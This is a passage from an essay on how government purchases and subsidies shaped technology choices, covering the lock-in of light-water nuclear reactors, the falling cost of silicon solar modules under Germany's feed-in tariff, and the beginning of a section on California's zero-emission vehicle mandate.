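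General Electric then took on the buyer's financial risk. In 1963 it sold the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey under a turnkey contract, in which the manufacturer builds the whole plant for a fixed price and pays for any overrun. General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Commission had quoted the year before. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Cowan counts 13 stations that American utilities ordered between 1962 and 1965, a period industry historians call the bandwagon market.

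Both manufacturers lost a lot of money on the 13 or 14 turnkey plants (the count depends on whether a contract with a capped price is included). They stopped offering such terms in mid-1966, but utilities ordered another 44 plants over the next year and a half, even though they now bore the risk of cost overruns themselves. This looks much like the introductory pricing that Liebowitz and Margolis expected to help the better design. Here it helped the design whose owners were ready to sell first, before anyone had shown that the design was better.

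Utilities had very little evidence to go on. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that they had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants came online. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Light water had no operating record at that size, so utilities can't have chosen it on that basis.

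The real cost of American plants rose throughout the period, so falling construction costs don't explain the loyalty to light water either. One study that Cowan cites found that the first completed plant cut the cost of future plants by 12% and the second by a further 4%, but other forces outweighed these savings from learning. With each order, confidence seems to have grown, along with the number of people who knew how to build and run this kind of plant. Increasing returns of that sort can lock in a design even while it gets more expensive.

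France gave up its own gas-graphite reactor design in 1969, only after Charles de Gaulle left office. The state electricity company had come to prefer light water, but his government had continued to support the French design. France then chose a standard pressurised-water reactor and built many of them.

Britain took longer to adopt light water. It had opened Calder Hall, a gas-graphite station, in 1956, and in 1965 it chose an improved version, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, over American light-water designs. The first one ordered, Dungeness B, did not supply electricity until 1983. In 1974 the government switched to a British heavy-water design, which the country's nuclear authority had rated above light water as early as 1962, but later dropped that too. It approved a pressurised-water reactor, at Sizewell, in 1987.

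### Cost estimates of the 1950s

Estimates from before the bandwagon market disagree badly about which design was cheapest. The figures below are those Cowan collected, in mills per kilowatt-hour.

| Estimate | Light water | Rival designs |
|---|---|---|
| American industry studies, 1951–53 | 6.4 (boiling), 6.8 (pressurised) | Fast breeder 6.5, sodium graphite 10.3 |
| J. A. Lane, from data given at Geneva in 1955 | 14.7 | Gas graphite 4.7 |
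| Project Size-Up, 1957, for Britain | 13.1 | Gas graphite 8.0 |
| Project Size-Up, 1957, for the United States | 19.6 | Gas graphite 17.9 |

Light water was the cheapest design in the industry studies, but only by a small margin. A fast breeder, which makes new fuel from uranium that does not split easily, fell between the two versions of light water on cost. Anyone who trusted these numbers could reasonably have backed the breeder, and breeders later proved very difficult to run. Cowan quotes no figures from these studies for gas graphite, the design that light water later had to beat in Europe.

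Gas graphite was cheaper in both of the later comparisons. Lane's figures make light water three times as expensive, though they probably overstate the difference. Cowan points out that the estimates for water reactors were based on fairly small plants, and engineers at the time expected large plants to be much cheaper per unit of output.

Project Size-Up is more informative because it covers the two countries separately. Light water cost 64% more than gas graphite in Britain but only 9% more in the United States. This is probably because gas-graphite plants were large and expensive to build but cheap to fuel, which suits a country where borrowing is cheap. If so, there may have been no single best reactor in 1957, and American and British utilities could sensibly have made different choices.

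The experts, too, had a stake in the outcome. In 1957 the trade journal *Nucleonics* ran a debate on whether reactors should use natural or enriched uranium. A vice president of Atomic Energy of Canada, which was developing heavy-water reactors, argued for natural uranium, and a Westinghouse representative argued for enriched.

These numbers show that light water had no clear cost advantage before the orders came in, as we would expect if the early push mattered. They don't establish that gas graphite would have been cheaper in the long run.

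### Did an inferior design win?

Cowan's critics reply, with good reason, that the American government did try the alternatives. Gillespie and colleagues list 22 entries for experimental power reactors up to 1970, 14 of which are not light-water designs. From 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission's Power Reactor Demonstration Program also offered utilities research help and free or subsidised fuel in return for building prototypes of various kinds. The table shows how several of these turned out.

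| Plant | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yankee Rowe | Pressurised water | Ran well |
| Dresden | Boiling water | Ran well, after its owners switched to private financing |
| Hallam | Sodium graphite | Metal casing around the graphite ruptured; the utility declined to buy the plant |
| Fermi 1 | Sodium fast breeder | Partial meltdown and constant operating problems |
| Piqua | Organic liquid | Carbon deposits jammed control rods and fuel |
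| Pathfinder | Boiling water with extra heating of the steam in the core | Never entered commercial operation |
| Peach Bottom | Helium and graphite | Led to a larger plant, Fort St. Vrain |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light-water reactors ran most economically and reliably in these trials, and that the Commission therefore narrowed the range of designs before commercial competition began. When the Commission reopened the programme in 1962, it asked for large plants using proven technologies. Touran likewise says that light-water reactors came to dominate because they performed steadily while the more exotic reactors struggled.

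This is strong evidence against the sodium, organic and early homogeneous reactors of the time, but much weaker evidence against gas graphite and heavy water, the designs other countries were building. The Commission's 1954 five-year plan included two light-water reactors, two cooled by sodium and one homogeneous, but none cooled by gas. A Congressional committee had to press for a gas-cooled plant, partly because it worried about relying on light water alone. The Commission gave the job to two firms that had never built one. Touran adds that the development team had little commitment to an idea that came from above. Costs rose sharply, and the Commission cancelled the plant in 1966, just before it was due to be fuelled.

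One homogeneous design, Oak Ridge's molten-salt reactor, also did better than the list of failures suggests. Its fuel circulated in a hot liquid salt, and it ran very well as a small experiment in the 1960s. The Commission ended the work to concentrate its money on sodium-cooled breeders, an effort that led to the Clinch River project, which was later cancelled.

The designs in the trials also started from unequal positions. A utility building a pressurised-water plant in 1958 could use pumps, valves and fuel research that the Navy had already paid for, and boiling-water reactors reused much of the same materials work. The makers of an organic reactor had to solve most of their problems for the first time. Most of the teams that lost their funding thought they needed another five or ten years. They had an interest in saying so, but a light-water programme without naval money might well have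 needed that long too. Several of their designs got only one prototype, so the Commission may have dropped a good one too early, as the planner in Cowan's bandit model can.

Sodium is the exception, because the Navy paid for that too. Cowan says Rickover settled on water before other studies were finished, which makes the choice look hasty. But Touran says Rickover at first preferred sodium, because a sodium plant would be more efficient and could use silent electromagnetic pumps. Touran cites nothing for this, so I would not give it much weight.

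Rickover ran the sodium and pressurised-water programmes in parallel. The sodium reactor went to sea in the *Seawolf*, where its superheaters, which raise the temperature of the steam, leaked. The land prototype had the same fault, but Rickover had insisted on building it at the same time as the submarine's reactor, so the fault was discovered too late to prevent it in the submarine. The Navy bypassed the superheaters, ran the submarine at reduced efficiency, and eventually replaced the whole plant with a pressurised-water plant.

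The two accounts can be reconciled if Rickover liked sodium in principle but chose water as the safer bet for the first submarine. Either way, the Navy compared the two designs at full scale and water won, so its choice was less arbitrary than the phrase "historical small event" suggests. But the Navy compared them only as submarine engines, and did not include gas or heavy water designs.

Countries that chose differently offer some further evidence. Cowan compares the operating records of the world's reactors up to 1987 and finds that heavy water did better than light water. Belgium and Sweden ran light-water reactors extremely well, so averaging by country narrows the gap, but heavy water still comes out ahead. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in regulation. A single utility, Ontario Hydro, also ran many of the heavy-water reactors, so some of their advantage may be due to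 its management.

Britain's record can support either side. Its advanced gas-cooled reactors were a disaster to build, yet Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s they were more reliable than other types. The Soviet Union was largely outside the American market and was developing seven kinds of reactor in the mid-1950s, but it went on to build many pressurised-water plants. That suggests light water had merits, although the Soviet navy's demand for submarines may also have influenced the choice.

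Light water has not been shown to be inferior. Heavy water and gas graphite were serious rivals, and light water became entrenched before anyone could tell which was best. Without the Navy, light water would probably still have been a leading candidate in the United States, which had plenty of enriched uranium and firms used to working with steam. It is much less likely that France and Britain would have abandoned their own designs for it.

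### What the steerers wanted

The Navy chose light water deliberately and got what it wanted, but the civilian outcome was largely a by-product. Officials wanted an American power station to show quickly, and a water reactor was the fastest way to get one. Their reasons for hurrying had little to do with which reactor was best. Eisenhower had promised to share peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and worry about falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain was common in Congressional hearings of the time.

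According to Gillespie and colleagues, the stated purposes of federal policy were to provide American industry with low-cost energy and to make the United States competitive in nuclear technology. The export record shows that the policy did well on competitiveness, but it did not deliver low-cost energy. Plants completed after 1975 took more than twice as long to build as earlier ones, and those completed after 1985 cost more than three times as much in real terms. American utilities ordered almost nothing after 1975, and later cancelled the few plants they did order.

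This had other causes besides the choice of design. New safety rules added to costs, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Manufacturers kept moving to larger and more complicated plants. About half of the utilities that went nuclear bought only one reactor, so they never got to use what they had learned. A gas-graphite industry that grew as fast, with the same inexperienced customers, might have had much the same trouble.

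Safety played little part in the choice between designs, although people were thinking about it. Christopher Hinton, who directed the construction of Britain's first reactors, reminded a United Nations conference in the 1950s that one of Richard Trevithick's early high-pressure steam engines had blown up and killed eight men. He thought the accident had delayed steam power by many years, and he wanted the nuclear industry to avoid a similar setback. Weinberg, who had recommended pressurised water for submarines, was arguing by 1984 for a new generation of "inherently safe" reactors. By then utilities had built or ordered most of the light-water plants.

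### Attempts to reopen the contest

The United States has been trying for decades to develop an alternative to the light-water reactor, but for most of that time with little money or focus. Between 1998 and 2015 the government spent about $2 billion on advanced-reactor research, spread over roughly a dozen technologies, or about $9 million a year for each. When light water had a much smaller lead, the Atomic Energy Commission spent an average of nearly $700 million a year (in 2010 dollars) on civilian reactor research.

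In 2020 the Department of Energy went back to something closer to a first purchase when its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program picked two designs and offered to share the cost of building a plant of each. One was Natrium, a sodium-cooled fast reactor from TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates. The other was X-energy's Xe-100, which is cooled by helium and fuelled with coated pebbles. Each company was to receive $80 million at first, out of a planned $3.2 billion for the whole programme, and to have a plant running within seven years.

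Natrium is further along. POWER (2026), a trade magazine, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, granted a construction permit for the plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, on 4 March 2026. It was the first permit in more than 40 years for a commercial power reactor not based on light water. Construction officially began on 23 April, less than three years before the plant was originally due to start commercial operation in 2028. The federal government could pay up to $2 billion of the cost of this single 345-megawatt reactor, as much as it spent on all its advanced-reactor research between 1998 and 2015.

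Enriched uranium was one of light water's advantages in America in the 1950s, and the fuel industry built up over the following decades serves light-water plants. A challenger therefore has to build up its own supply. Natrium needs uranium enriched well beyond the level that ordinary light-water plants use, and when the programme began no American company was producing it on a commercial scale. TerraPower's chief executive named the missing fuel supply as one of the project's two main risks, along with the cost and complexity of licensing a new kind of reactor.

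The Xe-100 received a construction permit on 9 November 2026 for four reactors at a Dow chemical works in Seadrift, Texas, but Dow has not decided to build them. According to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*, the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and a final one later. The plant will also need an operating licence before it can load fuel, and Dow does not expect it to start up before the early 2030s. A Dow vice president said in Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project* that the company would still look at competitiveness and whether it could afford the capital cost.

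Neither permit is much evidence about the market. One was the first American permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, and the previous plant of that kind, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, closed in 1989 after a poor operating record. Utilities had ordered other gas-cooled plants in the early 1970s but then cancelled them. Cowan notes that three of the six utilities were also planning light-water stations at the time and went ahead with all of those.

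A better sign would be repeat orders from customers who pay most of the cost. Some further plants are planned. PacifiCorp, the utility for which TerraPower is building Natrium, planned in 2021 to add another 1,000 megawatts of advanced nuclear capacity by 2040 if the first plant succeeds. X-energy hopes to use what it learns in Texas at a plant in Washington State with Amazon and the utility Energy Northwest, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott’s Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. The Navy, by comparison, had dozens of nuclear vessels at sea or under construction by the end of 1960. One subsidised plant of each new design is very little support for competing with the light-water reactor, which has been building up its lead for 60 years.

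China's gas-cooled demonstration plant at Shidaowan began commercial operation in December 2023. World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (2026) reports that builders have poured the first concrete for another high-temperature gas-cooled reactor at Xuwei, in Jiangsu province. The site is to supply heat as well as electricity. A second plant is more encouraging than a first, but the same project includes two 1,208-megawatt Hualong One reactors, which are pressurised-water reactors. Gas cooling may be finding a niche alongside light water, though it is far from replacing it.

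Molten salt reactors are at a much earlier stage. China's test reactor in Gansu province has a capacity of only 2 megawatts. The Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026) says that the reactor first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023, reached full power in June 2024, and by November 2025 had converted thorium, a metal more common than uranium, into usable nuclear fuel. China plans to build a 10-megawatt research reactor next, then a demonstration plant of around 100 megawatts by about 2035. Pipes and vessels would have to survive decades of radiation and salt at 600 to 700°C, and a small test reactor that has run for three years cannot show that they will.

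## Demand subsidies: how solar power became cheap, and which solar cell gained

The US Navy bought reactors for its own use, whereas a demand subsidy leaves the buying to others. Solar power is the best-known example. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a solar module, a panel of connected cells, cost about $29 per watt to make in 1980 (in 2015 dollars). By 2025 modules were selling for 9 cents a watt, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*.

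Solar power was competing with coal, gas and nuclear power, while different kinds of solar cell were competing with each other. To make crystalline-silicon cells, manufacturers cut a block of purified silicon into thin wafers and process each wafer. To make thin-film cells, they deposit a very thin layer of some other light-absorbing material, such as cadmium telluride, on a sheet of glass. Thin film needs much less material and suits mass production, but it has usually turned less of the sunlight into electricity. Subsidies clearly helped solar power compete with other energy sources, but it is much less clear whether they also decided which kind of solar cell won.

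### Satellites, calculators and Japanese roofs

Bell Laboratories showed the first silicon solar cell in 1954. A one-watt cell then cost $286, so powering an American home would have cost about $1.4 million, according to Varun Sivaram in the Breakthrough Institute's *A Tale of Two Technologies*. He adds that in the 1950s the US government spent less than $1 million a year on solar research and more than $2 billion a year on nuclear research, in 2017 dollars.

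Satellites were the first real market for solar cells. Batteries ran out after a few days in orbit, but solar cells kept a radio on the Vanguard I satellite of 1958 going far longer. The space programme and the Defense Department made up more than half of the world market in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet 2012). Electricity in space was worth paying for even at more than $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the later American wholesale price.

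The United States spent over $1 billion on solar research between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Nemet cites one expert's list in which almost all of the twenty most important improvements in solar cells date from that decade. *Big Promises and Fragile Coalitions* (Ergen, 2015) traces the rise and decline of political support for commercial solar power to a period of great uncertainty about future resource supplies.

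The industry kept growing anyway, because some customers bought solar cells at prices no power company would pay. They included telephone companies with remote relay stations, households far from the grid, and makers of calculators, watches and toys. Nemet thinks niches like these helped most when governments had not created them. These niches also show that solar cells would have kept improving without subsidies, though probably much more slowly.

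In the 1990s Japan began to subsidise rooftop solar panels, with a subsidy that fell each year and reached zero after ten years. A large factory takes years to pay for itself, so its owner needs to be able to predict demand. Nemet therefore argues that a predictable subsidy lowers costs more than a generous one that may suddenly disappear. His example of the second kind is California's wind and solar incentives of the early 1980s.

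### Germany's guaranteed price

Germany used a feed-in tariff, which guarantees the owner of a solar installation a fixed price for each unit of electricity. Its first tariff, in 1991, paid 90% of the average retail price, which was far too little to cover the cost of solar power and had no measurable effect. *Compulsive Policy-Making* (Hoppmann, Huenteler and Girod, 2014) describes what came next, using more than 700 documents and 21 interviews.

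From April 2000, grid operators had to buy solar electricity at 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, and utilities passed the extra cost on to their customers. The rate for new installations was to fall by 5% a year from 2002. At first the law covered 350 megawatts in total. Parliament raised this limit to 1,000 megawatts in 2002. At the end of 2003, it abolished the limit and raised the rate for rooftop systems to as much as 57.4 cents.

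| Year | Total solar capacity in Germany | Extra cost to electricity customers that year | Price of a complete system, per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 186 MW | €37 million | €6.00 (2002) |
| 2007 | 4,170 MW | €1.47 billion | €4.30 (2008) |
| 2011 | 24,678 MW | €6.8 billion | €2.05 |

Between 2004 and 2008, production costs fell much faster than the German government cut the tariff, so manufacturers and system owners made windfall profits. In 2009 a new law tied each year's cut to the capacity installed the year before. Even so, Germans installed 7,408 megawatts in 2010, about 45% of the world total, according to figures in *The Two Faces of Market Support* (Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues, 2013). This boom committed customers to 20 years of payments, because every new system kept its starting rate for that long.

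German politicians wanted clean electricity, but they talked more about creating jobs and building up a solar industry. Those two aims were the subject of 38% of the passages that Hoppmann and colleagues coded for 2000–2003, more than any other topic. Employment in the industry rose from about 4,000 in 2001 to more than 120,000 in 2011, although many of those jobs were in selling and installing panels.

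Much of the manufacturing went to China, whose factories grew by selling abroad, since China installed only 520 megawatts in 2010. Sivaram writes that a surge of Chinese panels cut costs by a third in 2011, and that the firms took enormous losses and survived on government support. In 2024 China produced 97% of the world's silicon wafers, 90% of its cells and 86% of its modules, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *photovoltaics supply chains*. German electricity customers therefore helped make solar power cheap worldwide, which was a success for climate policy. But Germany did not get the lasting lead in manufacturing that many of the law's supporters wanted.

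### What made modules cheaper

A learning curve cannot explain why costs fell, so Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik built a cost model from the parts of a crystalline-silicon module and how its makers produce it. Their equation for the cost per watt is:

C = [α/(σ·A·η·y)] · [A·v·ρ·ps + c·A + p0·(K/K0)^(−b)]

The second bracket adds up three costs for each cell. The first is silicon, where A is the area of the wafer, v the thickness of silicon used per unit of area (including waste), ρ its density and ps its price. The second is all other materials, at a cost of c per unit of area. The third covers labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, which get cheaper per module as the factory's yearly output K rises. K0 is the output of a reference factory, and p0 is the third cost there. b is set at 0.27, so doubling a factory's output cuts the third cost by about 17%.

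The first bracket converts cost per cell into cost per watt. A bigger or more efficient cell produces more power, so a larger A (size) or η (efficiency) lowers the cost per watt. A larger y, the share of production that is not faulty, also lowers it. The strength of sunlight, σ, and the share of the module that cells cover, α, are constants.

Kavlak and colleagues filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012:

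| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share of cost fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Silicon price, per kg | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon used (v) | 0.25 cm | 0.086 cm | 0.04 cm | 15% | 8% |
| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 156 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% |
| Typical factory output per year | 1 MW | 13 MW | 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% |
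| Share of production not faulty | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% |
| **Module cost per watt** | **$29.07** | **$4.08** | **$1.08** | | |

Cheaper glass, metal paste and other materials account for another 22% of the first fall and 14% of the second. The cost fell by 96% over the whole period on these figures, though MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* gives 97%.

It is hard to divide the fall in cost among its causes because they all changed at once. The paper's method averages each of the three costs over the period, using a logarithmic mean, and multiplies that average by the logarithm of the proportional change in each factor. Silicon, for example, cost $10.88 per watt in 1980 and $0.56 in 2001, which gives a logarithmic mean of $3.48. The price of silicon fell from $126 to $36 a kilogram, and the natural logarithm of 36/126 is about −1.25. Multiplying the two gives a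 saving of about $4.40 a watt, or 18% of the total fall of $25.

The study then attributes the gains in efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research, and the savings from larger factories to scale. It splits the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. It attributes the lower defect rate to learning by doing, meaning small improvements from repeating the same work. On this basis, research accounts for 59% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%.

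Scale became much more important after 2001. The paper's abstract describes it as "approaching R&D in importance" in those years, while MIT News calls it the largest factor. The paper's figures add up to 46% for scale and 43% for research, so the two were practically equal, and moving one item between the groups would change their order.

These results also depend on the choice of model. In an earlier study, Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to bigger factories, compared with 8% here, partly because he assumed that nearly all costs depend on factory size.

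### How much of the fall did policy cause?

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to enlarge the market, such as feed-in tariffs, caused about 60% of the fall in cost. They attribute to these policies all of the savings from scale (22%) and learning by doing (7%), plus half of the savings from research, for a total of 58.5%. They chose half because governments and companies had spent roughly equal amounts on energy research, and they assume that a dollar of either was equally useful. If company research had achieved nothing, which they think unlikely, the share would be about a third.

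The estimate assumes that without the subsidies, companies would have built no larger factories, gained no experience and done no research. That can't be quite right, given how long the industry survived by selling cells for calculators and telephone relays. And if subsidies had caused 60% of the $28 fall, modules would still have cost about $18 a watt in 2012 without them, yet the price had already reached $4 by 2001, when the German tariff was only a year old. The 60% is better understood as the share of savings that came through channels subsidies could affect.

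About $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001, so the overall figure mostly reflects the years before Germany's boom. When the periods are calculated separately, market policy accounts for about 57% of the fall up to 2001 and 75% of the fall afterwards. The later number is easier to believe, because managers and experts told Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues that subsidies were by then driving nearly all of the growth in demand. Costs also fell by almost three-quarters in the eleven years after 2001. Subsidies probably brought cheap solar power forward by many years, though nobody can say exactly how many.

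### Whether neutral subsidies favoured silicon

This evidence does not show whether silicon was the right cell to back. The model covers only crystalline silicon, so it cannot show what would have happened if the same money had bought thin film.

The German tariff paid the same rate for every type of solar cell, but it could still favor the type that was cheapest at the time. Suppose the tariff is 50 cents, silicon power costs 45 cents and thin-film power costs 55. Every investor buys silicon, even if thin film would cost 30 cents after a few years of large-scale production. Manufacturers then gain experience only with silicon, and the cost gap widens. One manufacturer's chief operating officer told Hoppmann and colleagues that the law "puts the best available technology on the roof."

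A 2013 study drew on interviews with 24 managers at nine solar companies in Europe, the United States, China and Japan, and with 16 outside experts. Makers of silicon modules said they had moved engineers out of research to build more production lines because demand was so high. Among 25 listed silicon companies, average research spending fell from about 5% of sales in 2005 to 1.5% in 2010, although total research spending rose because sales grew quickly. Specialised suppliers also began to sell complete silicon production lines, which made it easy for newcomers to copy the established design.

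Companies with newer cells had little to sell during the boom, and by the time they did, the minimum size for a competitive factory had risen. One manager said a 20-megawatt pilot plant had once been enough, but 100 megawatts now seemed more reasonable. A venture capitalist said expanding capacity often took more than €100 million. The head of a thin-film company said most venture funds held only €100–200 million and typically invested about 5% of that in each company.

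In the interviews, however, several young companies also said they could not have raised any money without the subsidised market. The boom also gave thin film a direct advantage for a few years, because demand for silicon exceeded supply between 2005 and 2008 and the price rose sharply. Thin film had 13% of the market in 2010. Then new silicon plants began production, the price fell, and the advantage disappeared.

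Some American challengers failed at this point despite public support. In 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian company that made tube-shaped thin-film modules and was counting on silicon staying expensive. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. Sivaram had worked for two other Silicon Valley start-ups that failed, and he says Chinese companies drove such firms out of business by selling at a loss. One American thin-film manufacturer, First Solar, survived and grew.

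The department also backed solar-thermal plants, in which mirrors concentrate sunlight to produce steam for a turbine. It guaranteed loans of about $1.6 billion for Ivanpah in California and $737 million for Crescent Dunes in Nevada, whose owner went bankrupt in 2020. A solar-thermal plant is a large construction project that engineers have to adapt to its site, while a module factory makes millions of identical panels, so module makers had many more chances to learn. A loan for one plant or factory was also little help against a rival technology that dozens of countries were subsidizing.

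Sivaram thinks that American tax credits and state renewable-energy mandates favored silicon, as the German tariff did. Newer cells also qualify, but developers mostly use these policies for silicon. Banks add to the effect by lending cheaply to silicon projects, because silicon has decades of performance data and 30-year warranties. Sivaram compares the situation to the lock-in of the light-water reactor, though he admits that nobody can tell yet whether solar power is locked in.

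### Silicon's own advantages

Silicon was well ahead before any of these subsidies began. Nemet wrote in 2012 that it had been overwhelmingly dominant for three decades, so it was already leading in the early 1980s. It had also started about twenty years earlier than thin film. Bell's silicon cell dates from 1954, while thin film for large-scale power dates only from the mid-1970s.

Part of that lead came from the computer chip industry. Chip makers had already learned to grow pure silicon crystals and slice them into wafers, and until the mid-2000s solar companies mostly used wafers that chip makers had rejected. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry account for at most 23% of the fall in module costs. Thin-film companies also borrowed techniques from makers of flat-screen displays, but they had no supply of material comparable to the chip industry's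 rejected silicon.

Silicon cells are also more efficient. The best laboratory silicon cell converts 27.4% of sunlight into electricity, compared with 23.4% and 21.0% for the two main thin-film types, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*. Higher efficiency lowers the cost per watt of glass, framing and installation. However, some of the efficiency gap may result from silicon's success, because the leading design attracts the most research.

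Subsidies probably widened silicon's existing lead and made it harder to find out how good thin film could become. This does not show that they favored the wrong cell. In 2013 Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues still thought it unclear which type would offer the best value, or whether silicon could ever compete with coal. Silicon can now compete with coal. Module prices have fallen by an average of 26.7% with each doubling of cumulative production, and large solar plants typically produce electricity for about 4 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the price Germany guaranteed for solar power in 2000.

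Sivaram worries about a later stage. Solar panels all produce most of their power around midday, so each additional panel is worth less than the last. He estimates that solar power loses more than two-thirds of its value by the time it supplies a third of a region's electricity. Silicon might then be too expensive, and the world would lack the alternatives it had neglected. Cheap batteries make this less likely, and the Fraunhofer institute now ranks solar and wind as the cheapest sources of electricity, even including storage.

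A government has to pay to keep several designs alive. The 2013 study suggests higher tariffs for promising young cells, more money for research and start-ups, and slower market growth, which one manager would have limited to 40% a year. But slower growth would have meant burning more coal and gas. For a government mainly worried about climate change, quick progress with a good cell may well have been worth more than a fair contest to find the best one.

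### Adding a layer to silicon

Silicon is further ahead than ever. It has about 98% of the market and thin film about 2%, according to *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), a technology roadmap from VDMA, the German engineering association. Thin film has still grown in absolute terms. Companies shipped about 706 gigawatts of modules in 2025, and thin film's share was about 14 gigawatts, nearly as much as the entire world market of 2010.

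The most promising newcomer is perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well and are cheap to make. Most companies put a layer of perovskite on top of a silicon cell instead of trying to replace silicon. In the resulting tandem cell, each material captures the part of sunlight that it converts best. Oxford PV, a British company, sold the first commercial tandem modules in 2024. It buys its silicon cells from other manufacturers, and its chief executive says these cells are by far the largest part of a tandem cell's cost (pv magazine, *Oxford PV targets 20-year lifetime for perovskite-silicon tandem modules by 2028*, 2026).

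Durability is the main obstacle. Oxford PV's modules were 25% efficient in January 2026, and the company hoped to reach 26% that year with a 15-year lifetime. It is aiming for a 20-year lifetime in 2027, which it considers critical for selling to large solar projects. Ordinary silicon modules already come with 30-year warranties.

Other companies are moving towards large-scale production:

- Qcells obtained the first UL and IEC certifications, the standard safety and quality approvals, for a perovskite-silicon tandem, as Norman (2026), in *Qcells secures ‘first’ UL, IEC certifications for perovskite tandem tech*, reports. It plans a very large factory that will add perovskite to its regular silicon panels, according to Canary Media's *Qcells aims to build a giant factory for next-gen tandem solar*.
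- Tandem PV has opened a Californian factory that can make 40 megawatts of modules a year, according to PV Tech's *Caelux, Tandem PV announce progress on US perovskite solar modules*. The company has also won a federal grant to expand production, as Willis (2026), in *Tandem PV nets DOE grant to accelerate perovskite technology roll-out*, reports.
- Caelux coats glass with perovskite, and the module maker Heliene lays it over ordinary silicon modules. They have announced commercial-scale production in Minnesota, according to pv magazine's *Heliene announces commercial production of perovskite tandem modules using Caelux glass* (2026).

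Tandem PV's factory could supply less than one ten-thousandth of the modules shipped in 2025, and the industry roadmap expects silicon-based tandems to pass 17% of the market only by 2036. But perovskite can enter the market more easily than thin film could, because its makers can use silicon's factories, suppliers and customers instead of competing with them. If tandems succeed, nearly every new panel will still contain a silicon cell.

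## Mandates and conditional subsidies: batteries and electric cars

Germany's solar tariff paid the same rate for every kind of solar cell, but car policy has often been more specific. California ordered manufacturers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which affected competition between petrol engines, batteries and fuel cells (which make electricity on board from hydrogen). China paid car buyers more if the battery stored more energy per kilogram, which affected competition between nickel-based and iron-phosphate lithium-ion batteries.

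Batteries have since beaten fuel cells in cars and are gaining on petrol, but much of the credit belongs to laptop and phone makers. In China, nickel-based batteries overtook iron phosphate ones while the subsidy favoured them, then lost the lead after that advantage shrank.

### California's mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, required carmakers to ensure that 2% of the vehicles they produced for sale in California in 1998 had zero emissions. The quota was to rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003, according to the regulator's own account, *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004). The rule was formally technology-neutral, but CARB regarded battery cars as the only ones that truly had zero emissions, according to *CA to Change Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements* (2001), a bulletin from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

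CARB relaxed the quotas before any of them took effect. In 1996 it dropped those for 1998 and 2001 and kept only the 10% quota for 2003. In 1998 it let carmakers earn partial credit for extremely clean cars that still produced some emissions. The board voted unanimously in 2000 to keep the programme, and the state began offering rebates of up to $9,000 to people who bought or leased a zero-emission car, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). In 2001 CARB asked carmakers for between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles, starting in 2003.

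WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (October 2001) reported that CARB had halved the 2003 requirement to 2% of sales. The trade magazine took this as an apparent admission that batteries were still too expensive and performed too poorly. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, remembers the early electric prototypes as quiet and smooth but agrees that their batteries were too costly and limited for most drivers. The mandate to offer electric cars couldn't supply a battery good enough to make people want them. Carmakers may also have learned from the repeated retreats that lobbying was cheaper than compliance.

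The mandate survived in weakened form, and ten other states adopted it. Under its rules, a company that sells more zero-emission cars than required earns credits, which it can sell to competitors that need them to comply. Tesla, which sells only battery cars, has earned more than $10 billion from such credits since 2017, according to Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026), an opinion article.

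That total includes credits from other emissions standards, so not all of it came from California's mandate. Still, the credits work like a subsidy that makers of the incumbent design pay to the challenger. They did little for battery cars in the 1990s, when hardly anyone had spare credits to sell. Tesla's $10 billion came after batteries had become much cheaper.

### The turn to hydrogen

When batteries disappointed them, officials put more hope in fuel cells. Public agencies and companies formed the California Fuel Cell Partnership in 1999. In January 2001, according to SEJ, CARB was about to scale back its near-term plans for zero-emission cars and raise its goals for hybrids, natural-gas cars and fuel-cell cars. President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for hydrogen research in 2003. Japan did more to create a market, subsidising both hydrogen stations and buyers of Toyota's Mirai,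 a fuel-cell car that went on sale in December 2014.

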